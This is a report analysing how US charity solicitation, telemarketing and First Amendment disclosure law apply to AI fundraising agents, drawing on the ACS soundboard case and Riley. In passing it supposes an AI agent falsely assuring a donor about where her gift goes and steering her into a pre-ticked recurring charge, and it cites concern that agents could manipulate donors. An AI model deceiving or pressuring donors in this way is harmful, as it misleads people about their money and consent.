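# Disclosure and Consent Rules for AI Agents That Ask People for Money

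## How the law regulates requests for money

Charitable solicitation law governs who may ask the public for gifts, what they must tell the people they ask, and what happens if they lie. Most of it is American state law, written with letters, doorstep collectors and phone banks in mind. It overlaps with federal rules on telemarketing and automated calls, which also cover ordinary sales. Since 2024, AI agents have been asking for money too. In this report, an AI agent is software built on a language model that decides for itself whom to contact, what to say or what to do next in pursuit of a goal. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets the goal.

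Suppose a nurse who gave $100 to her old university three years ago gets a text message. The sender introduces itself as Ella, the university's AI engagement officer. It mentions a new training ward at the nursing school and asks whether she would like to give again. She asks if the whole gift would go to the ward. Ella replies within seconds that it would, and adds a link to a payment page where the box for a monthly gift is already ticked.

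The exchange is fictional, but it closely resembles a reported case. In late 2024 *The Future of Fundraising*, a newsletter from Version2, the company behind some of the most widely used agents, described an agent that secured a donor's annual gift in conversation. The agent also got the donor to update their card details so that the gift would recur, which the charity's staff had tried and failed to do five times.

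The nurse might want to know whether the request comes from the university or from a software company that it pays. She might also want to know whether she agreed to receive appeals when she gave her phone number for a reunion, and whether she agreed to a monthly charge. If the answer about the ward was wrong, she might ask who is responsible, since no person wrote it.

### How much the software decides

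Products sold as "AI fundraising" vary widely in how much they leave to people. *Gravyty launches predictive fundraising engine in Raise* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of the more limited tools, which scores donors on more than two dozen signals, such as how often and how recently they gave, and recommends next steps to staff. Other tools also draft the email. In *Raising Money with Autonomous AI Fundraising*, a Wilmington Trust webinar from late 2025, Emily Groccia, an executive at Givzey, the company that makes Version2, calls all of these "enablement" tools because they have no effect until a person acts on their output. They raise few new legal questions because a staff member still chooses the donor and sends the email.

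Fundraise Up's *AI Fundraiser*, listed as "coming soon" on its product page, is an intermediate case. A video avatar named Gloria answers questions from visitors to a charity's website, using material the charity supplies. It then opens a payment form with the amount and campaign filled in, but the visitor has to complete the payment. Gloria composes its own answers, so it can make mistakes, but it does not seek out donors.

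Givzey's agents do write to donors first. Each "virtual engagement officer" holds a portfolio of about a thousand donors and contacts them roughly once a month, mainly by text and email. As Groccia explains in the webinar, one model decides whether a donor's next message should ask for a gift, build the relationship or give thanks. The system then writes the message using the institution's newsletters, web pages and past appeals. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025), Susan Lewers, who supervises such an agent at the Illinois Institute of Technology, describes "a moment of panic" when she found that it had made a year-end video and texted it to its whole portfolio before she had seen it. The video was fine. Lewers can redirect the agent but does not approve its emails in advance, just as she would not approve a colleague's.

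Blackbaud, a large supplier of fundraising software, says in *Agents for Good* that a customer can let the AI agent pick the most promising mid-level donors from the database. The company stresses human oversight, but presents staff review as an option, not a requirement for every message.

Human checking can also fall quickly. *The A.I. That's Already Raising Money* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, September 2024) reported that donors had to opt in before Givzey's agent would deal with them, and that fundraisers were reviewing what it sent. A year later, Bay Path University in Massachusetts chose the people for its agents' portfolios itself, told them about the agents and let them opt out. Its staff counted one opt-out in each portfolio of a thousand people. That may mean people were content, or that most people ignore messages they do not care about.

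### Why lawmakers regulate appeals

The usual checks on a seller (returns, complaints, going elsewhere next time) work badly for donations, because someone other than the payer receives what the money buys. Someone who buys a kettle finds out the same day whether it works, but a nurse who gives a university $100 for a training ward will probably never see the ward. She would get the same thank-you note if the university spent the money on something else.

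A company may promise to give a charity a dollar for every box it sells, up to a maximum. The lawyer Chansky (2024) notes in *Cause Marketing* that many state regulators dislike such caps because shoppers can't tell whether sales have already reached the limit, in which case their purchase would add nothing to the donation.

California treats a person who asks for a charitable gift as something close to a trustee. According to the law firm Adler & Colvin's summary of the state's rules, the request creates a fiduciary relationship with the donor, and both the charity and its fundraiser must use the money for the purpose for which they sought it. The state's bans on misrepresentation apply "regardless of injury", which makes sense when the victim could hardly prove or even notice an injury.

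### The regulated roles

State laws assign duties by role. The roles' names and details vary by state, but the outlines by Chansky and by Adler & Colvin agree on most of the following.

| Role | Who it covers | Typical duties |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | The organisation that benefits, together with its employees | Register before soliciting, unless exempt; in California, also control the fundraising that others do for it |
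| Volunteer | Someone who asks without pay | Light disclosure; none in California for those aged 18 or younger |
| Paid solicitor | A person or firm, other than the charity's own employees, that asks for gifts in return for pay | Register every year, post a bond, file the contract and report the results |
| Fundraising counsel | A paid adviser who plans appeals but does not ask donors for money or hold the gifts | Sign a written contract; in many states, register |
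| Commercial co-venturer | A business that promises that a purchase will benefit a charity | Sign a written contract and account for the money; in a minority of states, register |
| Fundraising platform | A website or app through which people request or make donations | Register in California, which created the category in 2021 |

The distinction between solicitor and counsel matters most for a company that sells AI agents. Chansky counts more than 40 states that regulate paid solicitors and about 40 that regulate counsel, but the duties on counsel are lighter, and Urban Institute's *Does the state require registration by fundraising counsel?* lists only 27 states that require counsel to register. A firm's category can depend on how it is paid. In California, an adviser who writes appeals for a flat fee is counsel, but one who takes a percentage of the gifts is a commercial fundraiser, the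 state's term for a paid solicitor. The statutory tests determine whether a vendor is still only advising when its software writes and sends the appeal, as the universities' agents do.

All of these definitions assume a legal person. California's covers any "individual, corporation, or other legal entity", and an AI agent is none of those. It cannot register, post a bond or pay a fine, so a regulator has to find someone behind it who can, and sometimes there are several candidates. My AIngel's *An AI guardian for the causes you love*, the website of a company named Agentic Tech LLC, invites volunteers to train a personal AI that fundraises around the clock, and promises that 85% of every donation will reach the charity. The volunteer is unpaid, while the company presumably keeps some of the other 15%. A regulator could arguably treat this arrangement as volunteering, paid solicitation or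 a platform, each of which carries different duties.

### What the rules require

Registration puts a solicitor on file before any money changes hands. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Charitable Solicitation Survey* (2019), Alaska required a paid solicitor to pay $200, post a $10,000 bond, file its contracts with charities and submit a copy of every script it used in the state. The script requirement works for a call centre but fits an AI agent badly. An agent that composes each reply has instructions and source material instead of a script, and a regulator could not learn from either what the agent wrote to a particular person. California's filing requirement carries over better because it puts a human name on record. At least ten days before most campaigns, a commercial fundraiser must identify the person who directs and supervises the work.

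Disclosure rules apply when someone asks for money. In California, a commercial fundraiser must give its registered name and state that it is a commercial fundraiser, both online and by telephone. According to Chansky, Florida also requires the legal name of the individual making the request, which an AI agent cannot truthfully provide.

These are mostly forms of purpose disclosure, which for an AI means telling people what its operator has set it up to get them to do, and for whom. None of the duties that Chansky or Adler & Colvin list would require Ella to make an identity disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI. That duty has to come from newer statutes about bots or from the operator's own policy. Givzey has such a policy, and Vezner reports in *Illinois Tech a Frontrunner in AI Fundraising* that donors at Illinois Tech can ask for a human instead. Chappell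 and Koshy (2026), in *Donor Perceptions of AI*, surveyed 1,020 American donors and found that 70.2% were concerned about bots portrayed as humans representing a charity.

Consent to contact is agreement to receive calls or messages, given before the first one arrives. An opt-out right is weaker, because the solicitor may start without asking and only has to stop when told to. American law on charity calls mostly relies on the opt-out. NASCO's *Charities and For-Profit Telemarketers Calling on Their Behalf* (2016), from the association of state charity regulators, explains that hired callers must keep a do-not-call list for each charity but don't have to check the national registry, as ordinary sellers do.

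Consent to payment is separate from both. The same federal rules require a hired caller to get "express verifiable authorization" for payments not made by credit or debit card. Even if the nurse welcomed the texts, that did not mean she agreed to a charge, and agreeing to one payment of $100 would not mean she agreed to twelve. A pre-ticked box does not reliably show which she agreed to.

Unlike the other tools, bans on deception apply to everyone who solicits, registered or not. In California a solicitor can misrepresent by word, by conduct or by leaving out a material fact, so Ella's assurance about the ward would seem to count as misrepresentation if the money went into the general budget.

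These bans do not obviously cover pressure that contains no falsehood. For example, an entirely accurate message that plays on a widow's grief breaks none of the prohibitions that Adler & Colvin list. Nathan Chappell, an executive at the data firm DonorSearch and co-author of the donor survey, worried in the Chronicle's 2024 article that a bot well versed in psychology and consumer research would not be able to distinguish asking from manipulating.

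### Who enforces them

States do most of the enforcement, usually through the attorney general. About 40 states, plus the District of Columbia, require charities to register before soliciting, according to Adler & Colvin, and a state can fine a charity that doesn't register or revoke its right to solicit. A charity with a passive "donate now" page can argue that it is not soliciting in every state where someone might read it. Under the Charleston Principles, non-binding guidance that state officials drew up for online appeals, the test is whether a charity targets people in the state or receives gifts from them through its website on a repeated or substantial basis. An agent that texts named alumni wherever they now live seems to be targeting them under almost any interpretation of that test. Givzey's agents already work for institutions in more than 40 states, according to company figures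 in Pulse 2.0's *Givzey*.

Many states, however, exempt religious bodies and accredited educational institutions from registering. Groccia put higher education at 63% of Givzey's partners in late 2025, so much of the early use of these agents has probably been at institutions that file the least with the states. The exemption does not generally cover a for-profit firm that an exempt institution hires to solicit.

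The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices nationwide but has limited power over charities. Its founding statute, as the law firm Venable (2002) explains, confines it to corporations that do business "for their own profit or that of their members". In 2001 Congress extended the telemarketing law to charitable appeals. FTC's *Section 1011 of the USA Patriot Act* explains that the commission then had to extend its telemarketing rule to for-profit companies that solicit on behalf of charities. Congress did not change the limit in the founding statute, and the commission concluded that the rule's application to charities was "unaffected". A federal court quoted that conclusion in *National Federation of the Blind v. Federal Trade Commission*.

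On appeal in the same case, Wilkinson (2005) explained that the rule binds professional fundraisers from for-profit companies, but not a charity's own staff or volunteers. Two callers could read the same words to the same donor, and federal telemarketing rules would apply to only one of them. Chambliss' *FTC Regulation May Extend to Charities* warns, however, that a nonprofit with enough commercial activity might also come within the FTC's reach, and that nobody can say with confidence how much is enough.

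The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) administers the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts automated dialling and calls that use an artificial or recorded voice. Its restrictions depend more on how someone places a call than on whether the caller seeks a profit, so they can apply to charities that the FTC cannot regulate, although nonprofits have some exemptions. The Act is also the main federal source of rules on consent to contact.

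If Ella misled the nurse, the attorney general of the nurse's state would have the clearest claim against the university. The FTC could pursue the software company but usually not the university. Whether the FCC got involved would depend on how the text was sent, not on what it said about the ward.

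## The Associated Community Services calls and the federal telemarketing rule

Associated Community Services (ACS) was a paid solicitor in Michigan that phoned people to ask for donations to cancer, veterans' and firefighters' charities. Between 2016 and its closure in September 2019, it placed more than 1.3 billion calls to more than 67 million phone numbers, an average of about 19 calls per number. In at least 90% of the calls, an operator listened and answered only with recorded clips, using a tool known as a soundboard.

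These figures come from the complaint that the FTC (2021) and 46 agencies from 38 states and the District of Columbia filed in federal court. The defendants settled, so the allegations never went to trial, though much of the evidence on spending comes from the charities' own tax returns and accounts.

### Where the money went

The charities typically paid ACS and its sister companies 80% to 90% of every gift. From 2016 to 2018 donors gave more than $90 million, of which the companies received more than $77 million. Some of the fees were split between two contracts, which hid the total. ACS took 55% to 60% under one contract, and a sister company took another 25% to 30% under the other for sending out pledge cards and banking the cheques. ACS's reports to state regulators then showed the charity keeping 45% or more. Many of the charities were small and left nearly everything to the callers,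 and some gave the sister company signed blank cheques so it could pay itself.

ACS told donors that gifts to five cancer charities would buy pain medicine for patients, but none of the five provided any. Other claims were about real programmes that received very little money. Callers for the Women's Cancer Fund stressed help with overdue rent and utility bills. In 2017 the organisation behind that name took in nearly $14 million and spent $17,485 on such help, about $250 for each of 70 women. ACS's compliance officer had called the spending "very modest" in an email to a senior manager and warned against overstating it.

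The FTC treated both sorts of claim as deceptive. An AI agent could easily make the second sort by accident, because a charity's newsletters describe its programmes but seldom mention what share of the budget each one gets. An agent that writes appeals from those newsletters could mislead donors by promising that their money will help people with the rent when little of the budget goes to that programme.

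According to the settlement, which the FTC (2021) announced in March, the defendants collected more than $110 million through deceptive appeals. Its terms, then awaiting court approval, permanently banned ACS, its sister companies and their owners from all fundraising and from selling anything by telephone. Several former managers, and two firms that had carried on the business, accepted a ban on fundraising for charities and on using recorded calls in telemarketing. The two firms also had to dissolve.

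The FTC suspended most or all of each $110 million judgment because the defendants could not pay. Four individuals agreed to turn over a combined $495,000, and two others agreed to turn over the proceeds of a vacation home and a ski boat. ACS and its associates had already faced 20 enforcement actions over their fundraising, so the bans probably helped donors more than the judgments did.

### Three calls at once

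Every soundboard call at ACS opened with a recorded request for a donation. The operator then listened to the reply and chose a clip that answered a common question or pressed the appeal. Soundboards can be fairly convincing. A Cato Institute article describes "response keys" that play short replies such as "I understand", "exactly" and "yeah".

ACS operators typically handled three calls at a time, wearing a headset at each ear and a third at the temples, with a keyboard for each call. Employees spoke of working with the left hand, the right hand and the "middle hand".

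CharityWatch, which rates charities, points out that the cost of paying callers normally limits how many calls a fundraiser can make, and that soundboard removed this limit. The complaint's figures support this, since they imply that the average call brought in less than ten cents, which would pay for very little of a caller's time. ACS called more than 1.3 million numbers ten or more times in a single week. It also used more than 6,000 different caller ID numbers, each with an area code local to the person it was calling, and replaced them as phone companies blocked them.

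The complaint lists the recordings as a separate violation from the lies, so even an honest soundboard call asking a stranger for money would have broken the federal rule.

### What the rule requires of a hired caller

The FTC issued the federal rule, the Telemarketing Sales Rule, in 1995, extended it to charity calls in 2003 and amended it to restrict recorded messages in 2008. Under its purpose disclosure requirement, a paid solicitor who telephones for a charity must promptly and clearly tell the person which charity the call is for and that its purpose is to ask for a donation. The solicitor does not have to volunteer how much of the gift it will keep, largely because of the constitutional limits on compelled speech. The required opening disclosures also do not include a statement that the caller is a machine.

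The caller may not misrepresent the charity's nature or mission, or what the gift will pay for. It must honour a request not to call again on that charity's behalf, and it may not call people repeatedly with intent to annoy or harass them. The ban on misrepresentation applies no matter who or what wrote the words. If a paid solicitor's AI agent falsely told the nurse by phone that her whole gift would go to the training ward, the solicitor could not defend itself by showing that no employee wrote the sentence.

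The rule is much stricter about recorded appeals, which a hired caller may play only to a charity's members and previous donors. The caller must also tell them how to opt out and give them a way to do it. According to the FTC, ACS did neither, so its soundboard calls were unlawful even when they went to previous donors.

Until 2024, the rule defined a "donor" as anyone whom a fundraiser had *asked* for a gift, so a company could argue that one unsuccessful call made a person a previous donor who could then receive recorded calls. Under the amendments in the FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024), a previous donor is someone who gave to that particular charity within the last two years, and a caller who relies on the exception must keep a record of the date. The nurse gave three years ago, so a hired caller could not play her a recorded appeal unless she counts as a member of the university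 in some other way.

A good deal falls outside the rule:

- **A charity's own staff and volunteers.** The rule binds only hired callers.
- **Most calls that people make to the solicitor.** The FTC describes the rule as generally limited to outbound calls, with some exceptions.
- **Most calls to businesses.** Since 2024 the bans on misrepresentation have covered these, but the do-not-call and record-keeping duties have not.
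- **Email and web chat.** The rule governs telephone calls. Its limit on recorded messages applies to an "outbound telephone call that delivers a prerecorded message", which is an awkward description of a text.

The last of these gaps is the largest for the agents now in use. Givzey's agents work mainly by text and email, so most of the FTC's detailed requirements for hired fundraisers would not obviously apply to them, even if the company counted as a paid solicitor. The general ban on deceptive practices would still cover a for-profit vendor. Calls from abroad are less of a problem because the rule covers those made into the United States, including the ones that one of ACS's successors placed from the Philippines and India.

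### Consent to payment

Under the rule, a hired caller may not submit anyone's billing details for payment without that person's express informed consent. A caller that already has the donor's account number must identify the account clearly enough for the donor to know which one will be charged, and must get the donor's agreement to use it. An AI agent that works from a database of past donors and their stored cards would constantly have to meet this requirement.

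Once someone agreed to donate, the ACS caller transferred them to a "verifier", who took the payment details. Verifiers spoke to donors one at a time, in their own voices, until late 2017 or early 2018, when ACS moved them to soundboard as well. After that, a donor could be called and charged without hearing anyone speak live. Verifiers typically verified gifts on two headsets and made new appeals on the third, because entering card numbers with the "middle hand" had proved too difficult.

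The 2024 amendments raised the standard for proving consent. The FTC had first proposed that callers who asked for consent aloud could keep the script as a record of the question. Under the final version, they must record both the question and the answer, clearly enough to show what the person agreed to, and keep the recording for five years. This suits AI agents better than the original proposal, since they have no script to file but can record every call at very little cost. A recording would show, for example, that an agent asked for $100 without mentioning that the charge would repeat each month.

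The telemarketing rule would not have helped the nurse with the ticked box for a monthly gift, because it does not cover web pages.

### The soundboard dispute

The industry and the FTC disputed for a decade whether soundboard calls counted as recorded calls, and no court gave a lasting answer. The federal appeals court in Washington recounts most of the dispute in *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (D.C. Cir. 2018).

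When the FTC restricted recorded messages in 2008, it said that an unwanted call is much more intrusive "when there is no human being on the other end of the line". The telemarketing company Call Assistant then asked FTC staff whether the restriction covered soundboard. It told them that a live agent heard every word the other person said, decided on the response, and could break in at any time. In September 2009 the staff replied that the restriction did not cover such calls. They reasoned that ordinary robocalls lacked a "live agent who controls the content and continuity of what is said". The letter applied only to the extent that a company's practices matched Call Assistant's description.

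People complained to the FTC that soundboard clips did not answer their questions, that no human came on the line when they asked for one, and that the call ended when they persisted. Companies also had operators run several conversations at once while using the 2009 letter as a defense against lawsuits. At a meeting in early 2016, a trade group's representative told FTC staff that no call centre would buy soundboard if each agent could handle only one call at a time, since the equipment would not pay for itself. This admission was damaging because the 2009 letter had treated the clips as a substitute for the agent's own voice, and an agent speaking in their own voice can hold only one conversation at a time.

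In November 2016 the staff withdrew the letter, effective May 2017. They now relied mainly on the wording of the rule. A soundboard call plays audio files recorded earlier, so it "delivers a prerecorded message" even if the operator chooses each one attentively. ACS nevertheless moved all its appeals to soundboard in October 2017, five months after the withdrawal took effect.

The Soundboard Association, the industry's trade group, sued. It reasonably pointed out that recorded clips deliver disclosures accurately every time, and that soundboard gives work to people whose accent or disability makes them hard to understand by phone. It also argued that the FTC should punish the abusers and leave the technology alone, and that the new position amounted to a rule, which the agency could not adopt without public notice and comment. A district court sided with the FTC on the merits. In April 2018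 the appeals court threw out both the decision and the case, with one judge dissenting, because a staff letter that did not bind the commissioners was not a final action that anyone could challenge. The court refused a rehearing that August, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2019). The litigation ended when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in a one-sentence order, *Soundboard Ass'n v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2019).

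The staff's view therefore remained in place, though no court decision still in force endorses it. After the appeal, the FTC told marketers that nothing had changed. The commissioners have since adopted the staff's position, first by voting 5–0 to bring the ACS complaint and then in the explanation of the 2024 amendments, where "prerecorded message" includes calls made with a "digital soundboard".

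### Speech composed during the call

An AI agent with a synthetic voice reverses the soundboard arrangement. The words are new, but no human chooses them.

| Kind of call | When the words come into being | Who picks each reply | Does the FTC treat it as prerecorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live caller | During the call | The caller | No |
| Traditional robocall | Before the call | Nobody | Yes |
| Soundboard | Before the call | A human operator, often on several calls | Yes, since the 2016 letter |
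| AI agent with a synthetic voice | During the call | The software | Unclear |

The two staff letters suggest opposite answers for AI agents. The 2009 letter excused soundboard calls from the rule's limits on prerecorded calls because a person controlled the conversation, and an AI agent meets that condition even less than ACS did. The 2016 letter applied the limits because the audio existed before the call. An AI agent's sentences do not exist until the other person has spoken, so under that reasoning the limits don't seem to apply.

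The FTC addressed AI calls in 2024 but did not settle the question. Its guidance for businesses states that "all the provisions of the TSR extend to AI-enabled calls", referring to the Telemarketing Sales Rule. That rules out a general exemption for AI, but it does not establish that every AI call delivers a prerecorded message, since the rule also covers human calls and not all of those do. The FTC's press release affirming that the ban on robocalls covers cloned voices does not establish this either.

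The FTC's explanation of the amendments is more detailed but harder to interpret. The FTC wrote that it chose the term "digital soundboard" to cover "any digital or sound technologies" that callers use to convey a spoken message. Taken literally, this would include an AI agent, but it would also include a person talking through a headset. In the same passage, the FTC wrote that the provision covers voice cloning "to the extent that the mimic or cloning creates a prerecorded message". That qualification would be unnecessary if every synthetic voice counted. The passage also concerns which records callers must keep, not what they may do. On the wording alone, speech composed live is probably not prerecorded.

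A company would be unwise to rely on this. Many calls will mix the two, and an agent that opens with a stored greeting or plays a fixed disclosure arguably delivers a prerecorded message. The rule also requires a telemarketer to connect anyone who answers to a sales representative within two seconds of the person's greeting. This requirement dates from 2003 and was aimed at dialling systems that rang more people than the call centre could talk to. The FTC has reasoned that a campaign of nothing but recordings always breaks it, because the people called never reach a representative. If a representative has to be human, a campaign run entirely by AI agents breaks it too, whether or not their speech is prerecorded.

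If live AI speech counts as prerecorded, paid solicitors can use it to call only members and recent donors, and must offer an opt-out in every call. If it doesn't, and the two-second requirement doesn't prevent such calls, they can use it to call anyone who hasn't told that charity to stop. An AI agent can make these calls without an operator, while ACS needed one operator for every three calls.

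The rule also requires callers to keep a copy of each unique prerecorded message and, for each call, a note of the script they used. Business groups objected that good callers depart from their scripts. If an AI agent's speech counted as prerecorded, its operator would in effect have to keep a copy of the speech from nearly every call, because nearly every message would be unique. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, also asked the FTC to require records of software that analyses callers' voices for emotion. The FTC answered that it lacked the evidence to require records of voice analysis or restrict its use, but would continue to monitor the issue. If an agent detected hesitation in a donor's voice and pressed harder, this part of the rule would therefore not require its operator to record that.

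The FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024), a separate notice from December of that year, extended the rule to calls that people make in response to advertisements for technical support. This amendment took effect in January 2025. A company whose AI agent makes charity calls must also consider the FCC's restriction on artificial voices. The ABA Banking Journal reported that the FCC ruled unanimously that this restriction covers AI-generated voices.

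## Riley v. National Federation of the Blind and the limits on compelled disclosure

ACS and its sister companies usually kept 80% to 90% of each gift, and the telemarketing rule did not require their callers to say so. States could not have ordered every caller to announce the figure, because the Supreme Court held in Riley (1988) that such an order violates the First Amendment, which protects both speech and the freedom not to speak. Riley is one of four decisions on charitable appeals that a state would have to take into account if it wanted to require AI agents to tell donors that they are AI.

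### Caps on fundraising costs

Schaumburg, a village outside Chicago, tried to keep out sham charities with a 1974 ordinance. It let a charity ask for money door to door or on the street only if the charity spent at least 75% of its receipts on charitable purposes, which did not include salaries, solicitors' pay or overheads. The village refused a permit to Citizens for a Better Environment, whose canvassers handed out literature and answered questions as well as asking for money. The group had spent 23.3% of its 1975 income on fundraising and another 21.5% on administration.

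The Court struck down the ordinance in *Village of Schaumburg v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1980), with one dissent. It reasoned that a charity's request for money is "characteristically intertwined" with information and argument about its cause, and that much of this advocacy would cease without the request. It therefore declined to treat charitable appeals as purely commercial speech, like ordinary advertising. The village had a good reason to prevent fraud, but the 75% test was a poor way to detect it, since an honest group that mainly does research or campaigning will necessarily spend more than 25% of its budget on salaries and administration. The village could instead prosecute lies and promote disclosure of charities' finances.

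Maryland's more flexible law capped fundraising expenses at 25% of the money raised but allowed a waiver if the cap would effectively prevent a charity from raising money. Munson, a for-profit company that promoted fundraising events for police associations, regularly charged more than 25% and sued. In *Secretary of State of Maryland v. Joseph H. Munson Co.* (1984), the Court ruled for the company by five votes to four. It reasoned that the waiver didn't help a charity that could have raised money more cheaply but chose to spend more on spreading its message, and that the law was wrong to treat high costs as an accurate measure of fraud. The same reasoning would probably defeat a cap on the share of each gift that an AI vendor may keep.

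### The percentage that fundraisers had to announce

North Carolina tightened its law in 1985, after a study found that the state's largest professional fundraisers had kept well over half of what they collected. The new law treated fees above 35% as presumptively unreasonable and made paid solicitors wait for a licence before asking for money. Before appealing to a potential donor, they also had to give their name, their employer's name and address, and the average percentage of receipts they had turned over to charities in the past 12 months.

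Fundraisers, charities and potential donors challenged the fee rule, the licensing requirement and the percentage disclosure, but not the duty to give a name and employer. The state said it was protecting charities, but nearly 60 charities outside the lawsuit supported the fundraisers. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down all three provisions.

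The licensing requirement failed because the law set no deadline for the state's decision. The Court held that even if a state may license fundraisers, it must grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. A regulator that held up an AI vendor's campaign indefinitely while it studied the software would face the same problem.

Seven of the nine justices agreed that the percentage rule was unconstitutional. Their argument went roughly as follows:

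1. Making people say something they would not otherwise say changes the content of their speech.
2. The state could not defend the percentage as a commercial detail about the fundraiser's profit, because a charity appeal is a single piece of speech and a court cannot apply one test to one phrase and another test to the next.
3. It made no difference that the required statement was a fact. A law could not make someone who supports a government project begin every speech with the average cost overrun on similar projects, even though the audience might find the number useful.
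4. The state therefore needed a weighty reason and a narrowly tailored rule, and it had neither.

In response to the state's reason for the rule, the Court noted that an appeal can benefit a charity by spreading its message, even if the charity receives little of the money. It added that donors know fundraising costs money and could ask what percentage goes to the charity, which another North Carolina law required the fundraiser to disclose on request.

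The rule was also badly designed. It burdened small and unpopular charities, which usually depend on hired fundraisers, while a charity's own employees could run an equally expensive campaign without disclosing anything. The disclosed percentage covered past campaigns, so the cost of last year's dinner dance could lower the figure for this year's cheap doorstep collection. The Court predicted that on the telephone, the disclosure would be "the last words spoken" before the donor hung up. It suggested that the state instead publish fundraisers' financial reports itself and enforce its laws against fraud.

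Chief Justice Rehnquist, joined by Justice O'Connor, compared the percentage to the information that securities sellers must disclose. He also complained that nobody had produced evidence of how the rule would work. That objection was fair, since the majority was guessing about what donors would do.

### The footnote on professional status

The Court was much more willing to let states require fundraisers to disclose that they are professionals. In footnote 11 of *Riley*, it observed that an employer's name, such as "Charitable Fundraisers of America", might not reveal this. It wrote that a state may require a fundraiser "to disclose unambiguously his or her professional status", and that a narrowly tailored requirement of this kind would be constitutional. California's rule that commercial fundraisers must identify themselves as commercial fundraisers seems to fall well within what the footnote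 allows.

Justice Scalia joined all of the opinion except the end of this footnote. In his view, a state may punish particular deceptions but may not impose a general disclosure rule on people who have misled nobody. He argued that donors already assume that solicitors get paid, and that volunteers can be expected to advertise that they are volunteers.

Scalia was right that the footnote went beyond the dispute, because nobody had challenged a duty to disclose professional status. The footnote is therefore weaker as precedent, but lower courts would probably follow it because the Court cited it approvingly in 2003, in an opinion that Scalia joined.

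### What counts as fraud

The 2003 case involved Telemarketing Associates, a company much like ACS. It raised money in Illinois for VietNow, a veterans' charity, under a contract that let it keep 85% of the proceeds. Between 1987 and 1995, the company collected about $7.1 million, of which the charity received about $1.1 million. The state's attorney general sued for fraud, but the Illinois courts dismissed the claims as an attempt to use fraud law to punish a high fee.

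A unanimous Supreme Court revived the suit in *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates, Inc.* (2003). The Court held that the fundraisers did not commit fraud merely by keeping 85% of donations or by failing to mention it. But callers had also allegedly made false statements about where the money went. One donor swore that a caller had told her "90% or more goes to the vets". Another donor swore to being told that none of the money would go on labour because the members were all volunteers. States may sue over such statements and use the fundraiser's fee as evidence that the statements were false.

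The Court, in an opinion by Justice Ginsburg, stressed that "[f]alse statement alone does not subject a fundraiser to fraud liability." Illinois would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraiser made a false statement about something material, knew it was false, intended to mislead the donor and succeeded.

This is awkward when an AI agent makes the statement. If Ella wrongly assured the nurse that her whole gift would go to the training ward, perhaps nobody at the university or the vendor knew about the statement, let alone that it was false. Many laws against misrepresentation require less proof than fraud. But in *Madigan* the Court left open whether the Constitution requires something like knowledge or recklessness before a state can hold fundraisers liable under such laws. An operator would probably argue in its defence that it does.

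### The lighter test for advertising

Sellers have much less protection against compelled disclosure. In the leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about an offer. A state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

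The Court narrowed this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, some of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centres had to state that they were not licensed medical facilities. The Court found, by five votes to four, that both requirements were probably unconstitutional. The *Zauderer* test did not apply to the notice about state services because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because its subject was highly controversial.

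The ruling on unlicensed centres is more relevant to AI because the notice they had to give was a true statement about the speaker, as "I am an AI" would be. The requirement failed even the lighter test because California had shown only a hypothetical harm, and because a centre with a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to surround those two words with a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. A short notice that addresses a demonstrated problem would be more likely to be upheld.

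### Recent rulings on AI and algorithms

None of the following rulings from 2025 and 2026 concerned an AI agent that had to identify itself. The closest is a ruling on New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which requires businesses that set prices using a customer's personal data to display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (Volokh, 2025, *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*). In October 2025, Judge Jed Rakoff applied the *Zauderer* test and dismissed a challenge to the Act by retailers.

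The retailers appealed, arguing in the National Retail Federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026) that Rakoff should not have used the lighter test. The same appeals court has since struck down a New York City law that required delivery apps to share customers' details with restaurants. According to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional* (2026), the court objected that the apps had to disclose information about their customers, not just about their own services. This distinction may help New York, because the pricing notice describes what the retailer itself has done.

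In September 2026, a federal judge in Montana ruled against a state law requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The ruling stops the state from enforcing the law against one former lawmaker and his political committee (O'Neil, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*, 2026).

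A charity challenging an AI disclosure law would cite the Montana case, because political advertisements and charity appeals both count as fully protected speech. The state could reply that a label on an attack advertisement casts doubt on the message, whereas "I am an AI" only identifies who is delivering the appeal.

Courts have also blocked health warnings that go beyond plain facts about a product. In Colorado, a judge suspended a requirement that social media platforms warn minors about alleged harms to their health. *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* (Calvert, 2026) describes the ruling as a victory for the right not to speak. In Texas, a judge blocked a food warning that purported to give the views of regulators in four foreign jurisdictions, and held that the *Zauderer* test did not apply, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Beverage Association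 v. Paxton*. These rulings are less threatening to rules that require AI agents to disclose that they are AIs, since nobody could reasonably dispute that fact.

In March 2026 a judge refused xAI's request to suspend a California law that makes AI developers publish information about their training data. LawAI notes the judge's caution that xAI might still win. The company has appealed. A ruling in California's favour would not settle what a state can make an agent tell a donor, because the law requires a published document rather than a disclosure during a conversation.

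### Identity and purpose disclosure in a charity appeal

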